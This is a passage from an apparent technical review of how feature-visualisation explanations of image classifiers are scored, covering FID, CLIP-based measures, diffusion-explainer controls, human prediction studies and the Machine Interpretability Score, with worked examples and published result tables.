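The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares a set of generated images with a set of photographs. A classifier, normally Inception v3, turns each image into a list of features. The score then compares the two sets' feature means, μ, and covariances, Σ, which describe how the features vary together:

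FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr( Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^{1/2} )

The subscripts stand for real and generated, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If the feature has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2 for photographs, and a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1 for generated images, the FID is 4 + 1 = 5.

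Three properties of the formula matter when comparing explanations:

- It uses only means and covariances, so it misses other differences, as DeepInversion's loss does.
- Its size depends on the scale of the features. Multiplying every feature by 10 multiplies the FID by 100, so values from different feature networks aren't comparable.
- It compares whole sets. If a set covers many classes, exchanging the "bee" image and the "volcano" image leaves the FID unchanged.

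Fel and colleagues therefore added a *plausibility score*, which judges images one at a time. It measures how far an image is from photographs of its own class, using the features in the network's intermediate layers. In the version they report, only the nearest photograph counts:

d(x) = min ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖, over photographs x′ of the class

Suppose an image has the features (3, 4) and the class has two photographs, with features (0, 0) and (3, 0). The distances are 5 and 4, so the score is 4. Lower is better, as with FID. A method that copied one photograph per class would get a perfect 0, so this score doesn't reward variety.

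### MACO's benchmark

Fel and colleagues used both scores to compare MACO with the Fourier method and with a search over raw pixels. They also measured *transfer accuracy*, the share of images that other classifiers assign to the intended class. The idea is that a pattern exploiting a quirk of one network should not work on the others.

The scores for the three target networks come from 500 images, each maximising the logit of one ImageNet class. The last column below averages the reported accuracies for six other classifiers.

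| Target network | Method | Plausibility | FID | Transfer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexiViT | MACO | 1473 | 230.68 | 80.8% |
| | Fourier | 1815 | 250.25 | 39.7% |
| | Pixels | 1866 | 247.12 | – |
| ViT | MACO | 1097 | 241.68 | 64.0% |
| | Fourier | 1817 | 257.81 | 40.0% |
| | Pixels | 1920 | 268.59 | – |
| ResNetV2 | MACO | 1248 | 312.66 | 91.3% |
| | Fourier | 1837 | 318.15 | 37.7% |
| | Pixels | 1933 | 346.41 | – |

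MACO did best on every score, and its images transferred better than the Fourier method's in all 18 pairings of a target network with another classifier. The size of its lead depends on the score. On ResNetV2, it was ahead by 54 percentage points in transfer accuracy but by less than 2% in FID.

Which network MACO suits best also depends on the score. Its images for ResNetV2 had the worst FID of the three networks but the best transfer accuracy. Evidently, an image can contain what classifiers need to recognise a class without looking much like a photograph.

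An image can have high transfer accuracy and still contain shortcuts, because the other classifiers were also trained on ImageNet and may have learned the same ones. Transfer accuracy can also be low for a correct explanation. If only FlexiViT relies on some background, an image of that background explains FlexiViT well, but the other six classifiers won't assign it to the same class.

#### Two sets of values for FlexiViT

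Fel and colleagues measured MACO and the Fourier method on FlexiViT again in their ablation, which removed MACO's parts one by one. The values differ from those in the benchmark.

| FlexiViT | Plausibility, benchmark | Plausibility, ablation | FID, benchmark | FID, ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 1473 | 571.68 | 230.68 | 211.0 |
| Fourier | 1815 | 673.3 | 250.25 | 259.0 |

Both plausibility scores fell by a factor of about 2.6 or 2.7, which suggests a change of scale, perhaps from using features from a different layer. A change of scale can't explain the FIDs, because one fell and the other rose, but a different selection or number of images might.

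MACO ranks first in both experiments, so the order seems reliable, but the size of its lead is not reliable because it is about 20 points of FID in one experiment and 48 in the other. MACO's FID changed by 20 points between the two measurements, as much as its lead over the Fourier method in the benchmark, so its 5-point lead on ResNetV2 is weak evidence.

One reason for caution is the small number of images. Standard FID features consist of 2,048 numbers per image, and 500 images give only a rough estimate of how those numbers vary together. Cropping may also affect the scores. Fel and colleagues made images of 512 by 512 pixels and kept the central 299 by 299, about a third of the area. This crop may cut off part of a single large object, but it loses little from an image that repeats a pattern everywhere.

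#### Why the benchmark leaves out learned priors

Fel and colleagues restricted the benchmark to methods without a learned image prior. They argue that methods with a generator would inevitably get better FID and plausibility scores, because the generator forces images to resemble natural ones.

A low FID would mostly reflect the quality of the diffusion model, which would produce realistic images from a random prompt without any target network. DiffExplainer does sometimes converge on abstract patterns, though, and these would probably score badly.

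The boundary isn't entirely clear, because MACO and VITAL don't train a generator but still get some of their realism from real images. MACO takes its magnitudes from ImageNet photographs, and VITAL copies feature distributions from 50 of them per unit. Because the benchmark excludes diffusion explainers, we can't use it to judge whether one is better than MACO.

### Recognition by CLIP

CLIP can classify images without any training on the classes in question, which is why this use of it is called *zero-shot*. Görgün and colleagues used it to score VITAL and its rivals in the following way:

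1. They put each ImageNet class name into 80 templates, such as "a photo of a {label}".
2. CLIP's text encoder turned each sentence into a vector, and they averaged the 80 vectors for each class.
3. CLIP's image encoder turned the generated image into a vector in the same space.
4. They computed the cosine similarity between the image's vector and every class's vector, and took the most similar class as CLIP's prediction.

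If a picture has a similarity of 0.24 to "bee", 0.29 to "daisy" and 0.12 to "volcano", CLIP predicts "daisy". The image counts as correct only if the search was for "daisy". In the top-5 version of the score, an image counts as correct if the intended class is among the five most similar.

CLIP is useful for evaluating the direct methods because it plays no part in making their images. It also makes mistakes on photographs, so its results need to be compared with its accuracy on real images, which is only 69.11% for photographs that ResNet50 classifies correctly.

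Generated images can even score higher than photographs. For the vision transformer ViT-L-16, CLIP recognised 68.17% of VITAL's images and 64.78% of the photographs. VITAL's images are not more realistic than photographs, and Görgün and colleagues compare some of them to paintings by Manet. They probably score higher because they are more typical of their class. VITAL averages the features of 50 photographs, while a single photograph may show the object from an odd angle or partly hidden.

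### A ranking that reverses

Görgün and colleagues made images for every ImageNet class with three random seeds. These are their results for ResNet50. Target accuracy is the hit rate on ResNet50 itself.

| Images | Target accuracy | FID | CLIP top-1 | CLIP top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | – | – | 69.11% | 92.23% |
| Fourier | 21.30% | 422.44 | 6.73% | 18.27% |
| MACO | 29.43% | 360.74 | 12.87% | 29.73% |
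| DeepInversion | 100.00% | 35.76 | 29.90% | 55.20% |
| VITAL | 99.90% | 58.79 | 66.62% | 92.56% |

DeepInversion leads on target accuracy and FID, but CLIP recognises more than twice as many of VITAL's images. (MACO's accuracy is far below what its own paper would suggest, although the settings and networks differ.)

The lead in target accuracy is one image in a thousand. The lead in FID is larger, but FID was computed with features from ResNet50, the network that DeepInversion used to make the images. DeepInversion's loss matches feature means and variances in that network, so it optimises something close to FID. VITAL has a similar advantage. CLIP's accuracy is the only measure in the table that doesn't depend on ResNet50.

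Another experiment shows that ResNet50's features for an image can resemble those for real photographs even when the image is hard to recognise. Görgün and colleagues reduced ResNet50's features for photographs of five dog breeds to a two-dimensional map, on which the breeds formed separate clusters. DeepInversion's images fell into the correct clusters, but Görgün and colleagues found it hard to see a dog in them.

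DeepInversion's results also depend heavily on how many images it optimises together. The scores in the table are for a batch of 64. When it optimised one image at a time, its target accuracy was still 100%, even though the FID rose to 123.77 and CLIP's accuracy fell to 4.73%.

CLIP's scores can also differ from a person's judgement. Görgün and colleagues found MACO's images more readable at a resolution of 1,024 pixels than at 224, but CLIP's accuracy fell from 12.87% to 1.60% and the FID also got worse. They treat the improvement as subjective. It may still be real, because CLIP ViT-B/32, the version they used, normally works on 224-pixel images, and shrinking a larger image can remove the detail that made it readable.

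#### Which network supplied the features

Görgün and colleagues write in one passage that they computed FID on the respective model, meaning the network being explained, and in another that they used features from ResNet50's penultimate layer. These descriptions conflict for the four networks other than ResNet50.

In the supplementary material, Görgün and colleagues give one FID based on ResNet50's features and another based on the target network's own. The values in the main paper match those based on the target network's features. The choice of features affects the ranking, as these pairs show.

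| Target network | Method | FID, target network's features | FID, ResNet50's features |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | DeepInversion | 0.20 | 93.26 |
| | VITAL | 0.27 | 79.40 |
| ConvNeXt | Fourier | 59.60 | 453.91 |
| | MACO | 62.55 | 369.64 |
| ViT-L-32 | Fourier | 1983.09 | 331.86 |
| | MACO | 2318.90 | 280.77 |

In each pair, changing the features used to compute FID changes which method has the lower score. For DenseNet121, DeepInversion has the lower FID only when the features come from the network whose stored statistics it matched.

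The table's values of 0.20 for DenseNet121 and 1983.09 for ViT-L-32 do not show which network has the more realistic images, because the two networks' features differ in scale.

Görgün and colleagues report that VITAL's FID is more than ten times better than other methods'. This holds against Fourier and MACO on ConvNeXt and ViT-L-32 when FID is computed with the target network's features. When it is computed with ResNet50's features for every network, VITAL still beats both methods on all five networks, but the better of the two has an FID only 1.6 to 6 times as high as VITAL's. Using the same features throughout is fairer for comparing methods, though it still favours any method that used ResNet50 to make its images.

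#### Two scores that respond differently to the same change

Versions of one method can also rank differently on FID and on CLIP's accuracy. Görgün and colleagues varied the number of reference photographs that VITAL uses for each class.

| Reference photographs | Target accuracy | FID | CLIP top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.47% | 40.30 | 57.60% |
| 10 | 99.83% | 48.94 | 62.37% |
| 20 | 99.87% | 54.45 | 62.90% |
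| 50 | 99.90% | 58.79 | 66.62% |
| 100 | 99.77% | 59.28 | 65.67% |

Going from 5 photographs to 50 made the FID worse but improved CLIP's accuracy. A possible reason is that averages over 50 photographs differ little from one another, so the images for a class become more typical but less varied. The loss of variety worsens the FID, while typical images are easier for CLIP to classify correctly.

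The two scores do agree when the references are clearly wrong. Adding 20 images from other classes to the references made both scores worse, raising the FID to 113.30 and lowering CLIP's accuracy to 47.30%.

### CLIP-IQA and Semantic CLIP-IQA

CLIP-IQA is a measure of image quality that needs no photographs and no list of classes. It compares an image with two prompts, "Good photo." and "Bad photo.", and gives the probability that the image is closer to the first. If s₁ and s₂ are the two cosine similarities and k is a scaling factor, about 100 in CLIP, the score is

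1 / (1 + exp(−k(s₁ − s₂)))

The score is 0.5 when the two similarities are equal, but 0.88 when they are 0.22 and 0.20. A small difference in similarity therefore has a large effect, and the scores of good images quickly approach the maximum of 1.

In *DEXTER*, Carnemolla and colleagues introduced a second version, Semantic CLIP-IQA, which adds the class name to both prompts, for example "Good photo of a bee" and "Bad photo of a bee". They compared five methods using both versions. The table gives the averages and standard deviations.

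| Method | CLIP-IQA | Semantic CLIP-IQA |
|---|---|---|
| Yosinski and colleagues, 2015 | 0.37 ± 0.19 | 0.33 ± 0.23 |
| Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2016 | 0.82 ± 0.15 | 0.72 ± 0.15 |
| GAN-style generator, 2016 | 0.74 ± 0.21 | 0.57 ± 0.30 |
| DiffExplainer | 0.89 ± 0.09 | 0.90 ± 0.05 |
| DEXTER | 0.94 ± 0.03 | 0.96 ± 0.03 |

(The main text of the paper gives DiffExplainer's semantic score as 0.89 ± 0.09.)

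The two diffusion explainers score highest, which Carnemolla and colleagues take as confirmation that diffusion gives better explanations. The table supports the narrower claim that diffusion images get higher CLIP scores. Stable Diffusion would probably score well on "Good photo." with almost any sensible prompt, whichever network it was meant to explain.

The order of the older methods is more surprising. Mahendran and Vedaldi's method has no generator, yet it scored higher than the GAN-style generator on both versions. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues compared seven methods by eye and thought that the generator gave the most natural colours and the most realistic overall structure. They called this judgement subjective, and they had developed the generator themselves, but the disagreement is still a reason not to treat CLIP-IQA as a direct measurement of realism.

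#### What the class name adds

Semantic CLIP-IQA is an imperfect test of whether an image shows the class, because the class name appears in both prompts. Suppose a picture of a bee has similarities of 0.30 and 0.28 to the good and bad prompts for "bee", and a picture of flowers has similarities of 0.24 and 0.22. The flowers are less similar to both prompts, but both pictures score 0.88 because the difference is 0.02 in each case.

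In practice, the class name doesn't fully cancel out. Adding it lowered the GAN-style generator's average from 0.74 to 0.57 and slightly raised the diffusion explainers' averages. The score therefore depends on the class, but in a way that is hard to interpret. CLIP's zero-shot accuracy is a clearer test because it compares the intended class with all the others.

### CLIP in the generator and in the score

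CLIP-based scores are not an independent test of a diffusion explainer. Stable Diffusion 1.4, which DEXTER uses, receives its prompts through CLIP's text encoder and was trained to generate images that fit the resulting vectors. A CLIP-based score then measures how well the image fits another vector from a CLIP text encoder. The wording can overlap too, since DEXTER's prompt begins "a picture of a" and one of the templates for zero-shot classification is "a picture of a {label}".

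CLIP scoring gives diffusion explainers an advantage over methods such as MACO, which generate images without captions. It can also hide errors shared by the generator and the scorer. Suppose the text encoder gives nearly the same vector to "a bee on a flower" and "a flower on a bee". The generator may then draw either scene for either phrase, and either scene will get a good CLIP score.

The evaluation is only partly circular. DEXTER's search maximises the target network's response and doesn't use the CLIP-IQA score. The score also depends on CLIP's image encoder, which Stable Diffusion doesn't use when generating an image from a prompt, so a badly drawn image can still get a low score. Circularity would be a bigger problem for a method like Vis-Lens, which moves images around in CLIP's own space.

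The CLIP score is a more independent check for VITAL, because neither the method nor its target networks contain CLIP. An accuracy of 66% would therefore be stronger evidence for VITAL than for a diffusion explainer. The published tables don't allow a comparison between the two, because MACO's benchmark leaves out generators, VITAL's table has only direct methods, and DEXTER's includes neither MACO nor VITAL. A fair comparison could use CLIP alongside a scorer that was not trained on captions, such as a classifier trained only on labelled photographs.

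### A "bee" without a bee

Pennisi and colleagues used DiffExplainer on the "bee" output of CaffeNet. During the search, the prompt moved closer to "flower", and the final images showed flowers with no bee. The GAN-style generator produced bees for the same output. They conclude that the classifier associates bees with flowers, which the older method conceals.

A different network and a different kind of prompt gave a similar result. For the "bee" output of Robust ResNet-50, the version of DiffExplainer that selects a real word produced the prompt "a picture of flower cluster". The search on CaffeNet also produced dogs, snow and trees for "dog sled", and an American flag for "flagpole".

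If the conclusion is right and flowers alone are enough for CaffeNet to predict "bee", the picture of flowers is a valuable explanation because it reveals a shortcut that a picture of a bee would not. The definitions of the scores suggest whether the picture of flowers would score high or low on each.

| Score | Likely result for a sharp picture of flowers |
|---|---|
| Hit rate on CaffeNet | high, because the search optimised it |
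| CLIP-IQA | high, because it is a good photo |
| Semantic CLIP-IQA | unclear, because both prompts mention a bee |
| Plausibility | fairly good if some photographs of bees are mostly flowers |
| Transfer accuracy | high only if the other classifiers have the same shortcut |
| CLIP zero-shot accuracy | a miss, because CLIP would probably choose a flower |

CLIP's accuracy would thus be higher for the GAN-style generator's bee than for the more informative flowers. The same is true of any score based on how well the image matches "a good photo of a bee" and not other classes. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that images which reveal spurious features might do worse on their own three scores.

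A low score for recognisability may therefore mean that the method failed to find a good image, or that the network doesn't need the object. A hit rate helps to tell these apart. If neither CLIP nor the target network recognises the image, the search probably failed. If only the target network recognises it, and does so confidently, the image may show a shortcut or an adversarial pattern. Realism then helps to distinguish the two, since a realistic picture of flowers points to a shortcut and static points to an adversarial pattern.

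#### Is it really a shortcut?

The flowers could have other causes. Pennisi and colleagues report that DiffExplainer sometimes gets stuck, depending on the seed. Stable Diffusion may also generate flowers more easily than a small insect, so the search may reach flowers first and stop once the classifier is confident.

The same thing happened with Robust ResNet-50, but this is weaker evidence for the shortcut than it seems. Both networks were trained on ImageNet, so both may have learned the shortcut. But both searches also used a diffusion model, and a bias towards flowers in the generator would affect both in the same way.

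Photographs would give a more direct answer. One could show CaffeNet flowers without bees and bees without flowers, and compare the "bee" outputs. If flowers alone rarely produce "bee", the generated image depends on something that photographs of flowers lack.

Another approach is to plant a shortcut in the training data, so that the right answer is known. Pennisi and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to estimate age from faces, using data in which each age group had a different ethnicity. Everyone aged 20 to 29 was East Asian, for example, and everyone aged 60 to 69 was White. DiffExplainer's images clearly showed the ethnicity assigned to each group. This is good evidence that the method can find a shortcut, although a perfect link between age and ethnicity is much easier to detect than most real shortcuts. Pennisi and colleagues judged the images by eye, but they could also be scored by the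 share that show the planted feature.

### Separating the network from the generator

An image from a diffusion explainer depends on the target network, the generator, the search and its starting point. To find out what the network contributes, an experimenter has to change one of these and keep the others fixed.

| Control | What changes | Has it been run? |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained target | the target network's weights become random | not in the main experiments on DiffExplainer or DEXTER |
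| Swapped target | a different trained network replaces the target | yes, for DEXTER |
| Misleading word | the search starts from a wrong word | yes, for DEXTER |
| Swapped generator | a different image generator draws the images | yes, for LINE, on one neuron |

#### An untrained target network

In this control, the experimenter gives the target network random weights and repeats the search with the same generator, settings and seeds. The randomised network has learned nothing about bees or anything else, so whatever its images have in common with the trained network's images does not come from the target network's training.

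The control would give every realism score a baseline. If DEXTER's images had a CLIP-IQA of 0.94 for the trained network and 0.92 for the random one, the score would measure almost nothing about the explanation. Similar scores seem likely, because the generator produces realistic images for both networks. CLIP's zero-shot accuracy, however, should fall to chance for the random network, about one in 1,000 images, because that network's "bee" output has no connection with bees.

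But passing this control isn't enough, because images made by prompting Stable Diffusion with only the class name would probably score very well on both realism and CLIP accuracy without using the target network at all. The random-network baseline measures how much realism comes from the generator, and the class-name baseline measures how much recognisability comes from the label.

The control would also be informative for VITAL, which gets the class from labelled photographs and not from the class output. Some of its accuracy on CLIP may therefore remain even when the network's features are random.

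#### A swapped target network

Carnemolla and colleagues trained two ResNet18 classifiers to distinguish faces aged 20 to 29 from faces aged 50 to 59. One learned from balanced data, and the other from data with too many men in the younger group and too many women in the older one. They ran DEXTER on both classifiers, using the same image generator and the same language model to write reports on the images.

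The reports changed as expected. Those for the biased classifier described men as overrepresented in the younger group and women as predominant in the older one, while those for the balanced classifier described both classes as unbiased. Since only the training data differed, this is the best available evidence that DEXTER's output depends on the target network.

This evidence is imperfect. The report on the younger group called the focus on men "slight" and listed skin tone and facial features first among the biases, although the researchers had introduced neither. Those two could be real biases in the classifier, tendencies of Stable Diffusion, or guesses by the language model.

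Carnemolla and colleagues also compared four ImageNet classifiers. DEXTER labelled "lion" unbiased in all of them, "jeep" biased in ResNet50 but not in its robust version, and "ballplayer" biased in all four. They suggest that the "ballplayer" result reflects a bias in the dataset. It could equally reflect the generator, if Stable Diffusion tends to place ballplayers in the same surroundings whichever classifier guides it. The "jeep" result can't come from the generator alone, because the generator was the same for both networks.

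The difference between the two networks' images could, however, come from chance, since two searches on the same network may also produce different images. The comparison therefore needs several runs per network. If images from two runs on ResNet50 differ as much as images from ResNet50 and its robust version, the difference between the networks explains little of the difference between their images. The experimenter could measure both differences with the same distance between image features and report them side by side.

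#### The misleading word

DEXTER's auxiliary loss rewards BERT for repeating the best word found so far. In the misleading-word test, Carnemolla and colleagues set the first remembered word to a wrong one, such as "lion" for the class "tiger".

The hit rate stayed almost the same, at 65.3% instead of 63.0% for spurious classes and 88.4% instead of about 88% for core classes. From a random start, the search for "patio" went through the words "head", "book" and "man", later reached "window", "house", "courtyard" and "terrace", and ended at "patio".

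The test shows only that the search can recover from a bad start. Carnemolla and colleagues present it as evidence that DEXTER's output reflects the classifier and not the biases of BERT or Stable Diffusion, but those two models were the same in both conditions, so any bias in them would have affected both equally. If Stable Diffusion always drew patios with the same furniture, for instance, the furniture would appear after either start, and the hit rate wouldn't reveal the bias.

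## Whether the scores agree with tests on people

People can judge an explanation by making predictions from it or by rating it. In a *prediction test*, they study the images made for a unit, then predict how the unit will respond to photographs they haven't seen. Their predictions are scored against the unit's actual responses in the target network. In a *rating test*, they say how clear an image is, how much it resembles a named thing, or which of several images they prefer, and these answers aren't checked against the unit's responses.

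Tests of how clear an image looks to people and how well it helps them predict a unit's response can disagree. In the altered network built by Geirhos and colleagues, a search for "feather" produces an image of a donut. People would rate it as very clear, but they would be wrong if they used it to predict that the unit responds to photographs of donuts. The flowers that DiffExplainer generated for "bee" look nothing like a bee, but they would help people predict the classifier's output if it really relies on flowers.

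### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how well people could predict the activations of hidden channels in GoogLeNet. Each participant saw nine images that activated a channel strongly and nine that activated it weakly. They also saw two new photographs from the ImageNet validation set, one from each extreme of the channel's activation, and had to pick the one that activated it strongly, with a 50% chance of guessing correctly.

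The ten participants were right 82% of the time with images from the Fourier method and 92% with natural exemplars. Without any images to study, they were close to chance. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with natural exemplars and were more often very confident.

These percentages include lucky guesses. If a person knows the answer on a share k of the trials and guesses on the rest, their accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2, so k is twice the accuracy minus one. Under this simple model, participants knew the answer 64% of the time with Fourier images and 84% of the time with natural exemplars.

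A second experiment, with 23 participants, varied how many images people saw.

| Images shown | Natural exemplars | Fourier images |
|---|---|---|
| One strongly activating | 73% | 64% |
| Nine strongly and nine weakly activating | 91% | 72% |

The second row repeats the conditions of the first experiment. Accuracy with natural exemplars hardly changed, but accuracy with Fourier images was ten points lower. Natural exemplars therefore have a reliable advantage, but its size is uncertain. People familiar with convolutional networks did no better than lay participants. Using channels chosen for their clear visualisations, most of which Olah and colleagues had singled out, made no significant difference either.

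Natural exemplars may have an unfair advantage because the test images are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that the purpose of an explanation is to show how units behave on natural inputs. This is a good reason to test people on photographs, but people may still use a shortcut. If the exemplars and the correct photograph all show dogs on grass, a person can match them without knowing whether the unit responds to the dogs or the grass.

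#### More networks and harder photographs

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, extended the test to 767 units in nine networks, with about 30 people judging each unit. People were about 80% accurate with natural exemplars, which helped them more than synthetic images did in every network where both were tested. The researchers made no synthetic images for vision transformers because they found no generally accepted way to make them.

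The settings for feature visualisation had mostly been tuned for GoogLeNet. To treat the networks equally, the researchers stopped each search based on the relative activation it had reached, instead of after a fixed number of steps. Synthetic images helped people more on a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes than on an ordinary ResNet-50, but natural exemplars were still far better.

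They then made the task slightly harder for two networks by drawing the test photographs from around the 99th percentile of activation instead of the very extreme. Accuracy fell sharply with natural exemplars and almost to chance with synthetic images, so in these networks the synthetic images helped people recognise the most extreme photographs but gave almost no help with slightly weaker ones. This illustrates in practice what Geirhos and colleagues proved, that knowing a unit's extremes need not reveal its other responses.

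### Covering part of a photograph

Supporters of feature visualisation claim that it separates what causes an activation from what merely appears alongside the cause. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues designed a prediction test for this claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021).

In one experiment, participants studied nine images for a GoogLeNet channel and compared two copies of a photograph that strongly activates it. Each copy had a square of 90 by 90 pixels covered. The square was placed where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants chose the copy that they thought would activate the channel more. If the channel responds to a dog's eye, for example, the right choice is the copy that leaves the eye visible.

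Each condition had 50 online participants. The two first authors also took the test, as experts.

| Images studied | Online participants | Two experts |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier images | 67% | 69% |
| Natural exemplars | 67% | 73% |
| Both kinds | 67% | 68% |
| Natural exemplars, blurred except for one patch | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

(The paper's abstract gives 68% for Fourier images, but its results section gives 67%, as does the project page.)

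Chance is the wrong baseline here. Without explanatory images, people still chose correctly 60% of the time, probably because they assumed that the channel responded to something prominent. Always choosing the copy that hides less of the main object gives 63%, as does always choosing the copy whose covered area had less pixel variation. With Fourier images, people did only about 7 points better than without images, and only 4 points better than these rules.

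The advantage of natural exemplars disappeared among the online participants. Perhaps natural exemplars helped in the earlier task partly because photographs resemble each other overall, which doesn't help when both choices are copies of the same photograph. This task may also be too hard to reveal a moderate difference. People did better when the two copies differed more in activation, and a fixed square can't always cover exactly the feature that matters. Either way, the result doesn't support the claim that synthetic images are better at isolating causes.

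#### The test of MACO

Fel and colleagues used the same task to compare MACO with the Fourier method on class outputs. Their 174 participants saw Fourier images, MACO images with or without the transparency mask, or no images, for units from VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer.

Participants who saw MACO images were significantly more likely to choose correctly than those who saw Fourier images. The mask made no significant difference. The Fourier group did not differ significantly from the group without images, so Fourier images did worse here than in the earlier study of hidden channels. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different units and networks. A non-significant difference also doesn't prove that Fourier images are useless.

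This is the best evidence that any direct method gives better explanations than the Fourier method. It doesn't show that MACO is worth using instead of a dataset search, because the study had no condition with natural exemplars.

People can also predict some of a class output's behavior from its name alone, which they can't do for a hidden channel. Someone who knows only that a unit is the "bee" output can guess that covering the bee will lower its activation. Comparing participants who see the images with a group that sees only the class name would show how much the images help.

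### Changing the unit instead of the image

Poor results in these tests could also come from the choice of unit. If a channel responds to both burritos and dogs, even good images of it may confuse people.

*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) compared individual neurons with directions found by *dictionary learning*. These techniques, such as sparse autoencoders, describe a layer's activations as combinations of learned patterns. Three experiments with 481 participants in total tested whether people could recognise a common visual pattern in the images that most activated a neuron or direction, and generalise it to new images.

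Dictionary directions were consistently easier to interpret than neurons in both ResNet50 and VGG16, and the advantage grew in deeper layers. ResNet50's dictionary directions were also easier to interpret than VGG16's, a difference between the networks that did not appear when comparing their neurons.

A method that visualises dictionary directions may therefore do better in a human test than one that visualises neurons, even if its images are no better. These experiments don't show which method makes the best images for a dictionary direction.

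### Ratings of VITAL and the diffusion explainers

The user studies of the newer methods mostly collect ratings and preferences. Pennisi and colleagues had 100 students rate images. DiffExplainer's images averaged 3.08 out of 5, compared with 2.40 for the rival images. This supports the claim that people find DiffExplainer's images better, although their average is still only near the middle of the scale.

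Carnemolla and colleagues tested DEXTER with 100 participants, who preferred its images for features that represent concepts but not for those that represent perceptual attributes, such as colour or texture. This fits the method's reliance on words. Separate results for the two kinds of feature are more informative than a single average because they show where the method has an advantage.

Görgün and colleagues tested how understandable VITAL's images are by giving 58 participants three tasks. With several tasks, the result depends less on the wording of one question.

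All three studies can show that people recognise or prefer an image, but not that the image correctly explains the unit, because participants could give the same answers about an image unrelated to the target network.

Ratings of a diffusion explainer may also reflect the quality of its generator. A useful control would add images that the same generator made for another unit and ask raters how well each set matches the target unit's natural exemplars. Both sets would look equally realistic, so a higher rating for the correct set would have to come from its content.

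### Predicting human accuracy automatically

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimated that running prediction tests on all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000, so they looked for properties of a unit's activations that would predict how well people understood it. They tried two, but units whose activation was concentrated in one part of the image were not reliably easier to understand, and neither were units that responded to few images.

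A more successful approach replaces the participant with a network that measures how similar two images are. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) used this approach to simulate the test with two photographs, and compared several measures of similarity. It used natural exemplars because people had found feature visualisations less helpful.

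Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, developed the idea into the *Machine Interpretability Score* (MIS). Let E⁺ and E⁻ be the images that activate the unit strongly and weakly, and let q⁺ and q⁻ be the two test photographs. The function s(q, E) is the average similarity between a photograph and a set of images, according to DreamSim, a network fine-tuned on human judgements of similarity. The score is calculated in three steps:

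1. For each test photograph, subtract its similarity to the weak images from its similarity to the strong ones: Δ(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻).
2. Turn the difference between the two photographs into a probability of choosing correctly: p = σ(α[Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)]), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) and α sets how confident the simulated participant is.
3. Average p over 20 different pairs of photographs.

Suppose q⁺ has a similarity of 0.5 to the strong images and 0.3 to the weak ones, and q⁻ has similarities of 0.3 and 0.4. Then Δ(q⁺) is 0.2, Δ(q⁻) is −0.1, and the difference is 0.3. With α = 6, p is about 0.86. (The paper gives α as 0.16. Multiplying cosine similarities by 0.16 could never produce the scores near 0.99 that it reports, so the calculation probably divides by 0.16, which is about the same as multiplying by 6.)

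#### How well the score predicts people

For natural exemplars, the MIS correlated with human accuracy at 0.80 across individual units. Each unit's human accuracy is measured from only about 30 answers, so it is noisy. If people's true accuracy on a unit is 80%, the measured value has a standard deviation of about 7 points. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel estimated that this noise limits the correlation to about 0.82, so 0.80 is close to the highest the MIS could reach.

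They also used the score to make predictions in advance. They picked the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units that nobody had tested in each of two networks, then ran the test with 236 new participants. People did best on the units with high scores and worst on those with low scores. The correlation was 0.85, though choosing units from the two extremes tends to raise a correlation.

The evidence for synthetic images is weaker because the reported correlation for feature visualisations, 0.95, was calculated from averages for whole networks, not from individual units. The table shows why this matters, using the same paper's correlations for natural exemplars with three different measures of similarity.

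| Similarity measure | Across units | Across networks |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | about 0.5 | 0.98 |
| DISTS | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| DreamSim | 0.80 | 0.98 |

LPIPS was much worse than DreamSim at predicting which units people would understand, but just as good at ranking networks. A correlation of 0.95 across networks therefore doesn't show that the MIS can predict which feature visualisations will help people.

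#### What a high score means

A high MIS means that people can probably match a unit's explanation to new photographs, but the unit may not be useful to the network. Even an untrained ResNet-50 scored above chance, apparently because many of its units responded to colour. The average score rose to about 0.93 after the first pass through the training data, then declined as the network became more accurate.

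Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel warn that researchers who optimise such a score may produce networks that do well on it but are still hard for people to understand. The same risk applies to image generation. A search for images with the highest DreamSim similarity to strongly activating photographs might find adversarial patterns that score highly but don't look similar to people.

Biessmann and Refiano (2019), in *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models*, hid parts of images according to three explanation methods, then tested how well people and a classifier could still label them. People's accuracy gave a clear ranking of the methods, but the classifier's did not. The task didn't involve generated images, but the result shows that a machine can't automatically replace human participants. The MIS is more credible because its developers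 checked it against human answers.

### Which scores have passed a human test

The table compares the intrinsic scores from the previous two sections, and the MIS, with the published prediction tests.

| Score | Evidence from prediction tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Activation, activation ratio, MAD | indirect, for Fourier images and natural exemplars | higher activation did not mean better predictions |
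| Hit rate | none found | – |
| Plausibility, FID, transfer accuracy | MACO and Fourier, on class outputs | same order as people |
| CLIP accuracy, CLIP-IQA | none found | – |
| MIS | natural exemplars, across units | correlation of 0.80 |
| MIS | feature visualisations, across networks | correlation of 0.95 |

These studies give indirect evidence on whether activation measures how much an image helps people, because they weren't designed to test that. Feature visualisations usually activate a unit much more strongly than photographs do, so if activation did measure helpfulness, they should have helped people more than natural exemplars. They helped less in the first task and no more in the second.

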